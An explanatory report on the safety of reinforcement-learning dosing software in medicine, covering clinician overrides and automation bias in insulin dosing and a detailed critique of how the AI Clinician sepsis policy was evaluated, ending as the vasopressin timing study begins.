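# Safety of reinforcement-learning clinical decision support: clinician oversight, acceptance of recommendations and unsafe dosing

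## How a learned dosing recommendation reaches a patient

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. Simple forms, such as a warning that two drugs interact, are routine in hospitals. Over the past decade, researchers have worked on a more ambitious form that learns from past patients' records what dose or treatment to recommend next. They use reinforcement learning, which trains software to choose the sequence of actions that earns the highest total reward. They have applied it to chemotherapy, mechanical ventilation, insulin and fluids for sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), among other treatments.

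Most of these systems are meant to advise. A doctor or nurse sees the recommended dose, decides whether to give it, and is expected to catch bad recommendations. Patients can be harmed if the clinician follows a bad recommendation or ignores a good one. Whether human oversight makes the software safe depends on how often each happens and how much harm it causes.

### From the record to the pump

Insulin dosing in intensive care is the clearest example of how a computer's recommendation reaches a patient, because some hospitals have used computer-advised doses there for about twenty years. Engineers built the programs described here by hand, without reinforcement learning, but a learned recommendation would reach the patient the same way. For example, a patient on an insulin drip might have a blood glucose that has risen to 220 mg/dL. Intensive care doctors generally want it below 180, though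 target ranges differ between units.

The route starts when a nurse draws blood. An analyser measures the glucose, and the result goes into the patient's record. The program described in *Design and implementation of GRIP* (Vogelzang, Zijlstra and Nijsten, 2005) fetched this value from the hospital's laboratory database, while the nurse typed in other clinical details. A false value at this point makes every later step unreliable. The nurse is best placed to catch it, by noticing that the number does not fit the patient and repeating the test.

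The software then calculates a new pump rate. No human watches this step, so only a limit that the designers set beforehand can stop a wildly wrong dose here. Safety engineers call such a limit a barrier, meaning a step that stops a hazard from reaching the patient. In the trial described in *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control* (2012), the program could not recommend more than 6 units of insulin an hour.

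Next the recommendation appears on a screen, usually with a time for the next blood test, and the clinician accepts, changes or rejects it. Changing or rejecting it is called an override. In *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients*, Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues (2017) tested a program called LOGIC-Insulin in a randomized trial with 1,550 patients in Belgium and the Netherlands. The bedside nurse had to confirm every recommendation and could overrule any of them. The screen also showed warnings about low glucose and possible typing errors, for instance in the patient's nutrition data.

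For many drugs, a doctor then signs an order, which a pharmacist may query. Insulin drips often don't go through this stage, because the nurse adjusts the rate within a target the unit has already set. Hospitals can also reduce the steps between a recommendation on screen and an order. Kristen Kulasa of UC San Diego reported at the *Hospital Diabetes Meeting 2020* that her hospital had used its own insulin calculator since 2004 and in 2017 built it into the electronic chart where nurses log the drugs they give.

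Finally, the nurse sets the pump and can still refuse a rate that looks wrong. After that, the remaining safeguard is the patient, who, if awake, may feel shaky and sweaty as glucose falls and call for help. But in the trial by Dubois and colleagues, 85% of the software group were on a ventilator at admission, so in practice the last check was the next blood sample, taken on average 2.3 hours after the previous one.

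That makes half a dozen places to stop a bad dose, but fewer people to do it, because one nurse may draw the blood, enter the details, confirm the recommendation and set the pump. If that nurse is wrong about the patient or trusts the screen too much, several of the checks fail together.

### How much happens without the clinician

Engineers describe such arrangements by their level of automation. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They argued that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them. For dosing software, asking what happens if the clinician does nothing is a good way to see this change.

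With advice on request, the clinician has to ask for a dose, read it and then write the order, and a busy clinician may never ask. With a default order, the software fills in the dose and the order waits for the clinician to confirm it. Accepting the dose takes a click, while changing it takes thought and perhaps a typed reason. With automatic delivery, the dose is given unless someone notices a problem in time to interrupt it. LOGIC-Insulin fell between advice on request and a default order, since the nurse had to respond to each recommendation but set the pump by hand. "A clinician remains in control" can describe any of these designs except automatic delivery, although the clinician has to do quite different things in each.

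### State, action, reward and policy

In reinforcement learning, the state is the patient's recorded condition at a given moment, which here means the glucose, the current insulin rate, the time of day and any recent food. The action is the treatment given, such as an insulin rate for the next two hours. The reward is a number that scores the result. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the clinicians' policy is whatever doctors and nurses did in the records.

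Training looks for the policy with the highest return, which is the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counted a little less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts; when it is close to 1, a dose's effects hours later count too. Because the effect of the same dose varies, the software is trained to maximize the average return over many possible courses.

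The later terms can change which dose has the higher return. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) describes insulin policies trained on simulated patients with a reward that is positive when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL and negative outside that range. Suppose a patient starts at 250 mg/dL and only the next three readings count. A moderate insulin rate brings glucose to 200, 150 and 110, which the paper's formula scores at about −2.6, 31.9 and 50.9. A high rate brings it to 110, 50 and 50, for scores of about 50.9, −9.8 and −9.8. The high rate scores higher on the first reading, but with γ = 0.99, the value used in the study's training, its return is about 32, compared with about 79 for the moderate rate.

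Choosing these numbers is a medical decision. The same formula gives a glucose of 50 and a glucose of 250 almost the same penalty, although 50 calls for treatment at once and 250 usually does not. Frost and colleagues added a penalty of 10,000 points for values below 10 or above 600. Other designers score only the final outcome. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave their software 100 points if the patient left hospital alive, minus 100 if the patient died, and no points before then. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* that survival leaves out side effects, cost and quality of life, and that a treatment that looks worse in the short run may be better in the long run. A policy can therefore score well on its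 reward and still recommend a treatment that the clinician or the patient would not want.

Anyone can read a fixed dosing rule and argue with it, because a committee has written down that above a certain glucose level the nurse raises the insulin rate by a certain amount. *Nurse-led implementation of an insulin-infusion protocol in a general intensive care unit* (2008) describes a unit that revised its protocol after it led to episodes of low glucose. The unit called for more frequent testing and encouraged nurses to use their own judgement alongside the protocol, whose status changed from "binding" to "guiding". Nobody writes a learned policy line by line, so to correct one, its developers have to change the records it learns from, the reward or the training method, or add a limit on what it can recommend.

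In behavioural cloning, a program learns to predict the dose that a doctor would have given in each state. It is trained to match the doctors in the records, including their habits and mistakes. Reinforcement learning uses the same records but also scores what happened after each dose, and the aim is to choose better doses than the doctors did.

### Learning from records only

In other fields, reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error, and a program can lose thousands of games while it learns. Hospitals cannot let software try out insulin rates on patients to discover which are dangerous, except in a formal trial with safeguards. Researchers therefore use offline reinforcement learning, in which the software learns a policy only from stored records.

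Learning from records has a drawback, because they show results only for doses that patients received. If doctors almost never gave a certain dose to patients in a certain state, the software has to estimate its effect, and an overestimate can make that dose look like the best choice. Lee and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the policy away from actions that clinicians seldom took and by lowering the estimated value of actions where data were thin.

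Off-policy evaluation uses the records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how they would have fared under another, before any patient receives a dose from the new policy. In a common version, researchers average the outcomes of past hospital stays, giving more weight to those in which the doctors happened to act as the new policy would have. The result helps them decide whether the policy deserves a trial. It cannot replace the trial, because it rests on few patients when the two policies seldom match, and because it assumes that the records include everything that influenced the doctors' choices. If doctors withheld a drug from patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded the frailty, the drug will look better than it is. The estimates can also be far off for technical reasons. In simulations by Frost and colleagues, when the training records had been averaged into blocks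 of hours, off-policy evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies went on to achieve.

### When the software and the doctor disagree

A policy that always agreed with the doctor would be harmless but nearly useless, because any improvement on current practice has to come from cases where the policy recommends something else. In a study of loop diuretics, drugs that make the body shed fluid, Lee and colleagues sorted patients into 60 states. In 36 of them the choice made little difference, so the policy left it to the clinicians. In 22 it recommended what most clinicians already did, and in the other two it went against the majority. The researchers estimated that the policy would have cut deaths from 3.8% to 2.2% among hospital stays that passed through those two states.

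That figure comes from off-policy evaluation, so it may be wrong, and the doctors may have had good reasons that weren't recorded. Disagreement between the policy and the doctors therefore doesn't show who is mistaken. A policy can only help where it departs from practice, but the further it departs, the fewer records there are to check whether it is right.

Judging oversight requires knowing both whether the recommendation was sound and what the clinician did with it. An unsafe recommendation is generally a dose so far above or below what the patient needs that it would put them at risk of serious harm, though each study defines the threshold differently. The hypothetical patients below are all on an insulin drip at 2 units an hour.

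| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound advice** | Glucose is 220 and rising. The software recommends 3 units an hour, the nurse sets the pump to 3, and glucose comes back into range. | Glucose is 220 and rising. The nurse distrusts the recommended 3 units and stays at 2. Glucose remains high through the night. |
| **Unsafe advice** | Tube feeding stopped an hour ago, but the record still shows it running. The software recommends 6 units an hour, the nurse confirms, and glucose falls below 40. | The nurse knows that the feeding has stopped, rejects the 6 units, lowers the rate and tests again within the hour. Glucose stays in range. |

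Real cases are harder to classify than invented ones because the patient receives only one dose, and nobody sees what the other dose would have done. Overriding an unsafe recommendation may also fail to protect the patient if the clinician's own choice is dangerous too.

### Automation bias and the acceptance rate

The worst case in the table is a clinician following unsafe advice. A well-studied cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should have prevailed. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, distinguish errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the software did not flag it.

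In one experiment, 120 medical students each worked through nine prescribing scenarios, every one containing a hidden error. The students made 320 prescribing errors without software support and 132 when the software gave correct alerts. When the software missed the real error and flagged a safe drug instead, they made 597. The students had a drug reference on the screen, and the researchers had told them to check the alerts against it.

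They were students, but experience gives only partial protection. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced. Training in AI does not seem to remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult a chatbot's suggested diagnoses, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Deliberate errors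 in the suggestions for half of the cases lowered diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points.

None of these experiments tested a learned dosing recommendation, and the researchers planted errors at a far higher rate than a hospital would tolerate. Rarer errors may be no easier to catch, though. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes a related effect called automation complacency, in which people are least likely to notice a mistake when the system has generally been reliable, when they are multitasking and when their shift is nearly over. A reliable dosing system used on a busy ward near the end of a shift would meet all three conditions.

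The acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that clinicians carry out, is a poor measure of safety because it doesn't show whether they rejected the unsafe ones. Some studies call this rate adoption or adherence. Suppose clinicians receive 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them unsafe, and override 20. The acceptance rate is 98% whether they rejected all 10 unsafe doses and 10 sound ones, or accepted every unsafe dose and rejected 20 sound ones.

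Nurses in the trial by Dubois and colleagues followed more than 98% of about 20,900 insulin recommendations. Of the 147 overrides that changed the dose by a unit an hour or more, the researchers judged only 14 justified, and just two of those were made to avoid low glucose, so most of the large overrides probably rejected good advice. The 98% figure also leaves out times when nobody consulted the program, and for one patient in ten, staff went more than eight hours without using it. The evidence for the program's safety comes from patient outcomes. Severe low glucose, below 40 mg/dL, occurred in 0.9% of the software group and 1.2% of the group whose nurses chose the doses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The software group spent 67% of the time in the target range, compared with 47% for the other group.

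Most overrides can also change the dose in the same direction. Amrein, Kachel and colleagues (2014), in *Glucose control in intensive care*, counted 59 overrides among 3,285 recommendations from another insulin program, and 54 of them lowered the dose. One of the main reasons was that the nurse simply felt uneasy with the rate. One nurse set 5 units an hour when the program had proposed 15. That may have protected the patient or needlessly delayed treatment, and counting overrides does not show which.

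### How little has reached patients

Insulin programs built by hand have been through randomized trials with hundreds of patients, but most learned policies have not. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, published between 2016 and 2026. In 45, researchers tested the policy only against historical records, and in two they used simulated patients. The other three included a prospective trial in humans. One adjusted electrical brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and another guided a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery. The only trial of drug dosing tested insulin dosing for type 2 diabetes in Shanghai.

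The 45 include the AI Clinician, a sepsis dosing system published in 2018. In Frost and colleagues' list, 36 of the 50 studies used some version of MIMIC, a database of patients at one hospital in Massachusetts. For most learned dosing policies, then, there are no figures on what clinicians did with the advice or what happened to the patients who received it.

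## The AI Clinician: learning sepsis doses from hospital records

The AI Clinician recommends how much intravenous fluid and how much vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels) to give an intensive care patient with sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained it on records from a Boston hospital and described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2018). They reported that patients would on average have done better on its doses than on the doses their doctors chose. Many later studies reused their data and design. Other researchers, including some of the original team, showed that an estimate of this kind can prove little.

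### Why the best doses are unknown

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The blood vessels widen, and blood pressure can fall so low that the organs receive too little blood. Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics and support the circulation with fluids to add volume and with vasopressors. They usually aim for a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) of at least 65 mmHg.

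Doctors can treat low blood pressure in sepsis with more fluid, a vasopressor or both, and practice varies widely. Excess fluid collects in the tissues and can injure the organs, while too much vasopressor can deprive parts of the body of blood. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) listed the questions that decades of research had left open: how much fluid a given patient needs, who needs vasopressors and when to start them, and what blood pressure to aim for. Randomized trials had found no difference in deaths between higher and lower pressure targets. A small trial had suggested that less fluid might be better, and another had found that starting norepinephrine early brought shock under control more often.

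Trials like these measure average effects, but a doctor has to treat an individual patient. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to the AI Clinician's advice, sepsis is so complex that a treatment's effect on an individual's outcome is largely unknowable. The AI Clinician was built in the hope that the records of tens of thousands of past patients, treated in different ways, would reveal these effects.

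### From hospital stays to a policy

Komorowski and colleagues selected adults who met the standard definition of sepsis, a suspected infection together with failing organs. They found 17,083 intensive care stays by such patients in MIMIC-III, the Boston hospital's database, and used 80% of them for training and the rest for testing. They ran a further test on 79,073 stays in 128 other American intensive care units, taken from a database held by Philips, the medical device maker.

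For each stay, the researchers extracted 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, blood tests and treatments already given. The data covered up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, divided into four-hour steps. Within each step, they averaged measurements such as heart rate and added up quantities such as urine output. They filled most gaps with the last recorded value.

A clustering program then sorted all the four-hour steps into 750 groups of similar steps, and each group became a state. A patient might be in state 517 at noon and state 203 at four o'clock. Two more states represented death and discharge. The method treats the current state as a complete description of the patient, so how the patient reached that state makes no difference.

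The researchers divided the doses of each treatment into five levels. The first level was zero, and each of the other four covered a quarter of the non-zero doses that doctors had given. Combining the levels of the two treatments gave 25 possible actions.

| Level | Vasopressor (µg per kg of body weight per minute, as norepinephrine) | Fluid (mL per four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
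| 2 | Up to 0.08 | Up to 50 |
| 3 | 0.08 to 0.22 | 50 to 180 |
| 4 | 0.22 to 0.45 | 180 to 530 |
| 5 | Above 0.45 | Above 530 |

The reward came only at the end of the record. It was 100 points if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and minus 100 if not. The discount factor was 0.99, so a death late in the record counted almost as much as an early one.

Next, the researchers counted how often each action in each state had led to each other state. If doctors had given a certain dose 100 times in state 517 and 30 of those patients had moved to state 203, the model put the chance of that move at 30%. They discarded any transition seen fewer than five times. The counts give every action a value:

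Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here T is the chance of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, R is any reward received on arrival, and V is the value of the new state. Suppose a low dose has a 60% chance of leading to a state worth 80 and a 40% chance of leading to a state worth 20. Its value is 0.99 × (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20), or about 55. If a higher dose leads to each state half the time, its value is about 50, so the program picks the low dose.

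The value of a state depends on the policy followed from then on. The program therefore used policy iteration. It started from a random policy, calculated the value of every state under it, switched each state to its highest-valued action, and repeated these steps until the policy stopped changing. This finds the best policy for the model, which will be the best policy for patients only if the model represents the effects of the doses correctly.

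The researchers built 500 such models from different random samples of the Boston records. They ranked the models by the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for each policy's estimated value on the held-out records, and kept the top one. In the Philips records, the estimated value of this policy was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' own. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. Deaths were also lowest among patients whose doses had happened to match its advice. This comparison is discussed in the next section.

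A value of 84.5 is remarkably high. A survivor whose record lasts 13 steps scores 100 × 0.99¹³, or about 88. On records of that length, 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 18%, close to the 16.4% of these patients who died in hospital. A value of 84.5 corresponds to about 2%, which would mean that almost everyone with sepsis in intensive care could have survived. Even without discounting, it would mean a death rate below 8%. According to the 2018 paper, attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce deaths with new treatments had uniformly failed. An improvement this large from adjusting two old treatments is a reason to examine closely how the researchers estimated it.

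### Importance sampling

They used importance sampling, a form of off-policy evaluation in which each record's weight depends on how much likelier the recorded treatments would have been under the new policy than under the doctors' policy:

w = [π₁(a₁ | s₁) / π₀(a₁ | s₁)] × [π₁(a₂ | s₂) / π₀(a₂ | s₂)] × …

The numerator π₁(a₁ | s₁) is the probability that the new policy would choose the first recorded action in the first recorded state, and the denominator is the same probability for the doctors. There is one fraction for every step. The value of the new policy is then the weighted average of the returns G over all N records:

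V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_N G_N) / N

Komorowski and colleagues used a variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, which makes the estimate vary less but adds some bias.

Multiplying the fractions across many steps can leave few records with any weight. If doctors chose the recommended action half the time at each of ten steps, the chance that a record matches the policy throughout would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about 17 of 17,000 records would match. If the new policy always gives its recommended dose, each of those 17 gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and every other record gets zero because at least one of its fractions is zero. The estimate then depends on only 17 patients, and one more death among them would raise the estimated death rate by about six percentage points. Of the 3,417 held-out Boston records, about three would match.

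To avoid discarding records, the 2018 team evaluated a softened policy that gave the recommended action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions, so no record had a weight of exactly zero. In the example, however, complete matches would still carry an average of 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, of the total weight, so the estimate would rest on hardly any more patients than before.

It is generous to assume that doctors agree with such a policy half the time. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a similar sepsis policy on the same Boston database, with 750 states and the same kind of 25-action grid. Only about 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero, and this count is the effective sample size. Those patients' records averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients.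 Even a policy that copied the doctors' most common choice in every state matched only 167 patients.

Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the five people behind the AI Clinician, co-wrote that study, which appeared five months before the *Nature Medicine* paper. The same arithmetic applies to the AI Clinician, although the count does not carry over directly because the AI Clinician is a different policy evaluated with the softened method. The *Nature Medicine* paper gives confidence intervals but does not report how many patients carried most of the weight. Another of its checks suggests that the result was less secure than the headline figures imply. When the researchers estimated the doctors' policy in 500 different ways, the AI policy was clearly ahead (its lower bound above the doctors' upper bound) in 66.4% of cases.

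### The policy of giving nothing

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) wrote that one of the published results "does not pass the smell test." Komorowski and colleagues had estimated the value of giving no fluid and no vasopressor to any patient, and in most of the 500 models this policy scored higher than the doctors' treatment.

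In their reply a month later, the authors accepted the result and explained it. A record matches the no-drug policy only if the patient received neither treatment, and doctors leave patients untreated when they are not very ill, so importance sampling compares the healthiest patients with everyone. Gottesman and colleagues had already found the same thing in an experiment where never treating anyone appeared to beat every other policy under one version of the method.

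Komorowski and colleagues denied that the AI Clinician had benefited from this bias, because it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave and so could not be selecting untreated patients. This answers only part of the objection, because the patients whose treatment matched the policy at every step may have been healthier than average in some other way, as the very short stays of Gottesman's 25 patients suggest. Even if their explanation is right, the scoring method can still rank a plainly dangerous policy above ordinary care, which is the most important point for safety.

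Jeter and colleagues also argued that a policy can score well by differing from the doctors in the hardest cases. Some patients die despite the best available treatment. Their deaths count against the doctors, but don't affect the policy's score if it would have treated them differently. The AI Clinician's developers replied that disagreement is uninformative whichever side was right, and that there was no sign of a tilt towards less sick patients. They are correct that the method has no built-in preference, but it still leaves the policy almost untested on the patients for whom a wrong dose would be most dangerous.

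The reply also offered evidence that the underlying model was accurate. Of 2.5 million patients simulated under the doctors' policy, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% in the records. This comparison does not test the model's predictions for doses that doctors seldom gave, because the simulated patients received the same mix of treatments as the real ones.

### Doses that doctors rarely tried

Gottesman and colleagues reported in 2018 that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the records linked aggressive treatment with death. Hardly any very sick patients had gone untreated, so the software rated minimal treatment as potentially better based on very little data.

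Jeter and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to re-create the AI Clinician. Their version recommended no treatment while one patient's mean arterial pressure stayed below 65 for hours. Komorowski and colleagues objected, with reason, that this was a different model. It used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments and 40% of whom had died. They also called the patient "cherry-picked", since the real doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. Results for one patient from a re-created model are weak evidence about the original. Jeter and colleagues had asked for the original code in October 2018 and received a link to it only days before they published.

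The authors' stronger defence was that they had limited the AI Clinician to actions that doctors took relatively often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, nearly a third, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less. Five per cent is also a low bar for evaluation. If each choice were independent and had a 5% chance of matching the recommendation, three in a row would match in only one of every 8,000 records. The restriction excludes doses that nobody had tried, but it doesn't ensure that there are enough comparable patients to show whether the recommended dose is better.

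Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice and least reliable for discovering new treatments. Komorowski, Faisal and Celi co-wrote the guidelines, but their own system fits them poorly because it would have raised the share of time patients spent on vasopressors from 17% to 30%.

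### How sick the patient was

Under the guidelines, readers should ask whether the software had all the information that influenced the doctors. Early fluids, for instance, can look harmful if the sickest patients get them first. This problem is called confounding, and it is a concern for the AI Clinician's main recommendation, which is to give less fluid. Palmer and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Care*, found it hard to tell whether that recommendation reflected cause and effect or only an association.

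The 48 variables, which include blood pressure and many blood tests, capture much of how sick a patient is. A doctor at the bedside also sees mottled skin or growing confusion, and knows what the surgeon found. The 2018 team addressed one extreme case by excluding patients whose treatment had apparently been stopped as futile. Doctors who turn off a dying patient's vasopressors are no longer trying to prolong life, and software that counted this as a treatment decision would learn the wrong lesson. The team assumed treatment had been withdrawn if doctors had stopped vasopressors by the end of the data collection period and the patient died within 24 hours of that point.

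As Gottesman and colleagues stressed in 2018, no calculation can confirm that the records contain everything relevant. Only people who know the disease can judge that. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), the core difficulty of the intensive care studies is still that the sickest patients are treated differently for reasons the record captures only in part.

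Compressing a patient's data into a state can also lose information. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same records into 100 clusters five times, changing only the random starting point. The treatments recommended by the later four runs agreed with those of the first just 26% of the time, so a patient's recommended dose could depend on that arbitrary choice. Jeter and colleagues added that a state doesn't record trends, so a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing may look the same as one who is recovering.

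### A reward that arrives at the end

Jeter and colleagues objected to rewarding the software only for 90-day survival. They argued that fluids and vasopressors act on blood pressure within minutes or hours, and that software trained that way will miss these effects. It might learn to give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is normal. The four-hour time steps add to this danger, because a patient's blood pressure can crash and recover after treatment within a single step.

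Komorowski and colleagues replied that better numbers on the monitor do not always mean better survival, and cited trials in which treatments improved oxygen levels or urine output but left patients no better off, or worse off. They wrote that doctors often give too much fluid in pursuit of such targets. The guidelines also warn that software rewarded only for blood pressure could overdose patients with vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues have the better argument about what to aim for.

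A reward that comes only at the end provides less evidence, though, because researchers have to judge a whole sequence of decisions at once. That is why complete matches matter so much and why there are so few. When a reward comes at every step, as with glucose readings, researchers can learn something from each dose. On vasopressors at normal blood pressure, the authors replied that nobody knows the best time to start them and that low doses might help patients who are not yet in shock. They also acknowledged that the AI Clinician "could have learnt some incorrect decisions in this first model."

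### Other hospitals and departments

Choosing the best of 500 models favours any model that did well on the held-out records by chance, so the original claim relied heavily on the test on the Philips data. Most studies of the time had no such test. But the researchers excluded 331 of the 459 intensive care units in the Philips data because the units recorded fluids or vasopressors too rarely, and they found more than 10,000 different labels for norepinephrine prescriptions. Survival at 90 days was unavailable, so they used survival to discharge.

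Jeter and colleagues questioned whether the data left after the exclusions could validate anything. They noted that patients who got much less fluid than the AI Clinician recommended died more often in Boston but no more often in the Philips hospitals. The AI Clinician's developers attributed the difference partly to the small number of Boston test patients and partly to doctors' uncertainty about whether restricting fluid is harmful. They defended the exclusions as the cautious choice, and it is hard to see what else they could have done with hospitals that did not record the doses. A more basic limitation is that both tests used importance sampling to score the policy, so a flaw in the method that produced a misleadingly good score in Boston could do the same in 128 other units.

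A policy may also fail to transfer because care differs. According to the 2019 guidelines, it may not work at another hospital, or at the same hospital a year later if standards of treatment change. The Boston records run from 2001 to 2012 and come from intensive care, where patients have frequent blood tests and a nurse close by. An emergency doctor in the first hour of treatment has far less of the information that the 750 states rely on. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, suggest studying emergency departments separately, because the staff there work under more stress and specialize less in sepsis, so their decisions may vary more.

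### Do the records contain the answer?

Park and colleagues asked whether such records hold enough information to learn from. A policy can be learned only if doctors treated similar patients differently and those differences affected what happened to the patients. They took hourly data on 33,779 patients from a newer version of the Boston database and from a multi-hospital one, and trained 81 models to predict how three standard severity scores would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Only some of the models learned from the treatments given over that period.

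Knowing the treatments barely improved the models' predictions of how patients would fare over the following hours. When the researchers replaced the true doses with zeros, or with doses shuffled among patients, the prediction errors stayed within about 0.1 standard deviations of one another. A second set of models did poorly at predicting the doctors' doses from the patient's condition, especially for fluids. So doctors' doses did vary, but the variation was barely reflected in how the patients fared.

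The finding may mean that a range of reasonable doses works about equally well, in which case no software could find a much better one in these records. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their models may instead have failed to make good use of the treatment data. They call the results preliminary, and their models predicted severity scores rather than survival. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with a policy whose estimated value implies that changing the doses would prevent most deaths.

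Other work has questioned how learned policies are scored. *Position* (2024), a paper calling for a critical reassessment of the field, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The ranking of learning methods changed with the measure of success and with how researchers had set up the problem. In some cases, choosing treatments at random scored better than the learned policies, so a high score alone is weak evidence that a policy is safe.

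*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment in a registry of 129,000 patients, has since proposed a six-step checklist for routine use, based on earlier warnings by Gottesman and colleagues. By this checklist, the 2018 AI Clinician paper does not meet the first step, because it reports no second estimate of the policy's value from a method that models outcomes instead of reweighting records. It also omits the last three steps, which look for confounding that acts through the reward. Nobody has yet validated the checklist on other data, and a second estimate can also be wrong. In the 2018 experiments by Gottesman and colleagues, the model-based method gave the learned policy a value of about 70, although for stays of average length a score of about 50 already meant that every patient survived.

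*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) tests the policy's behaviour directly. One of its audits adds random noise to creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, while leaving blood pressure and the other measures of circulation unchanged. If the recommended dose changes a lot, the policy may be relying on a pattern in past treatment instead of on the patient's circulation. Doctors could dispute the choice of creatinine, since failing kidneys affect how much fluid a patient can tolerate. The test needs no estimate of how many patients would have survived, so it can reveal a fragile policy even when few records match the policy's recommendations.

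Researchers still use the basic design despite the criticism. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (November 2026) uses a language model to propose treatments. It chooses among the same number of combinations, 25, draws its patients from the same Boston database and judges the result by off-policy evaluation. The study included the 571 patients who met the researchers' criteria.

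### Has anyone treated patients with it?

The 2018 paper called for clinical trials with real-time data. In their 2019 reply, the authors described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and said they had tested it only on past records. Neither paper reports outcomes for any patient treated on the system's advice. The entry in Frost and colleagues' review is consistent with this, but it concerns the original paper and does not rule out later use at the bedside.

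The AI Clinician's developers continued to work on it. Festor, Jia, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used it as a case study in safety and retrained it to avoid certain hazardous doses. Other researchers have shown its recommendations to clinicians in experiments that measured how doctors react to the advice, but not whether patients would live longer. Park and colleagues wrote in 2024 that ethical concerns hindered testing such treatment policies on patients, and that it was still unknown whether public records could yield one that improves on current care.

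## The vasopressin study: do patients do better when doctors agree with the algorithm?

In septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, blood pressure stays so low that the patient needs a vasopressor. Doctors usually start with norepinephrine and may add vasopressin if the response is poor. Guidelines support adding vasopressin but are fairly flexible about when. A 2026 review, *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, says the recommended time is when the norepinephrine dose reaches roughly 0.25 to 0.50 µg per kg of body weight per minute.

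Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin as the second drug. Each hour, their policy recommends whether to start it, whereas the AI Clinician recommends doses. The study, OVISS, found that patients were less likely to die when their doctors had done what the policy would have recommended. But the patients whose doctors agreed with the policy may have differed from the others in ways that affected their survival. The comparison may therefore be less reliable than it sounds, even though it uses actual deaths rather than an estimated policy value.

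### Training on one decision

The researchers trained the policy on records from 3,608 adults at five California hospitals who were already receiving norepinephrine. They kept another 628 patients from the same hospitals for an internal check. They then applied the policy to 10,217 patients at 227 other American hospitals, using a newer version of the Boston database, the Philips database and records from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. About four in ten of these patients died in hospital.

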